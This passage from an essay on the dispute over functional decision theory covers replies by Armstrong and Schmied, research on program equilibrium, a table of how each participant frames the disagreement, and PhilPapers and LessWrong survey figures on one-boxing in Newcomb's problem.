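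Armstrong replied on 3 July. In response to the original version of the joke about fingers, he offered to be counted too, since he was "just barely" a published academic decision theorist. He accepted that the critics were right about FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares state it, but blamed the formulation, not the idea. He also pointed out that game theorists had been working on something similar for years without adopting FDT. In research on "program equilibrium", which Moshe Tennenholtz named in 2004, each player submits a program that can read the other players' programs. At first the programs could cooperate only if their code was identical. Later work, including some by MIRI researchers, extended cooperation to programs with different code. A causal decision theorist can accept those results because each program actually reads the others. The results therefore don't show that an agent should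 cooperate with a copy it can't observe.

Elias Schmied published the third post, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, on 8 July. He takes up Christiano's and MacAskill's diagnoses and asks what follows if LessWrong writers were wrong to think they were doing decision theory. His own view is less conciliatory. In the summary of his series *Decision theory and metaphysics*, he says that the full LessWrong view makes no sense without metaphysical commitments, and that he will argue those commitments are true.

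LessWrong readers' votes gave the critique −13 points, Armstrong's reply 36 and Schmied's post 61, according to a list the site attached to MacAskill's note. These totals are weak evidence because they mix agreement with judgements about tone and quality. But Schmied, like Bentham's Bulldog, separates what is rational from what it would be good to have committed to, so readers seem willing to consider that distinction when it comes with a reason to keep FDT's recommendations.

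The table shows where each participant locates the dispute, using the three kinds of difference defined at the start.

| Participant | What the dispute is about | Kind of difference |
|---|---|---|
| Christiano, on updating | What decision theory is for and what "right" means | Wording or question |
| MacAskill | Whether to assess acts or decision procedures, and whether Guaranteed Payoffs holds | Question, then answer |
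| Demski | Whether a decision problem includes how the agent came to face it | Question |
| Shlegeris | Whether to look for a simple rule that would work well in an agent | Question |
| MIRI's defender in 2019 | Which criterion of rightness is correct | Answer |
| Soares in 2022 | What "you" refers to | What the agent is |
| Schwarz | Which choice is rational in the situation she is in | Answer |
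| Bentham's Bulldog | Whether good dispositions make acts rational | Answer, unless FDT is only about programming |
| Schmied | Commitment in practice, metaphysics underneath | Question, then answer |

### Counting one-boxers

Surveys give a rough idea of how far the two communities differ. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers, 39% of respondents accepted or leaned towards taking two boxes in Newcomb's problem and 31% towards taking one. The others were undecided or gave some other answer. Specialists favour two boxes more strongly. In the 2009 edition, about six in ten of the decision theorists who responded chose two boxes and about a quarter chose one. LessWrong's readers favoured one box in the site's 2012 survey, with about 61% for one box and 7% for two.

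The communities clearly differ, but these figures don't measure support for FDT. The question was about the ordinary version of Newcomb's problem, in which EDT also recommends taking one box, so a philosopher who chose one box may reject everything else that LessWrong writers say. LessWrong's readers also weren't an independent sample, since many first encountered the problem in Yudkowsky's arguments for one-boxing.

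The figures also can't show whether the two groups understood the question the same way. One respondent may tick "one box" because she thinks one-boxing is the rational act, and another because she wants to be the kind of person who one-boxes. A more useful survey would ask both groups three separate questions: which act is rational when both boxes are open and full, which disposition is best to have before the prediction, and which program is best to install in a machine that will meet such predictors. If the groups differ only in which question they prefer, their answers to all three should match.
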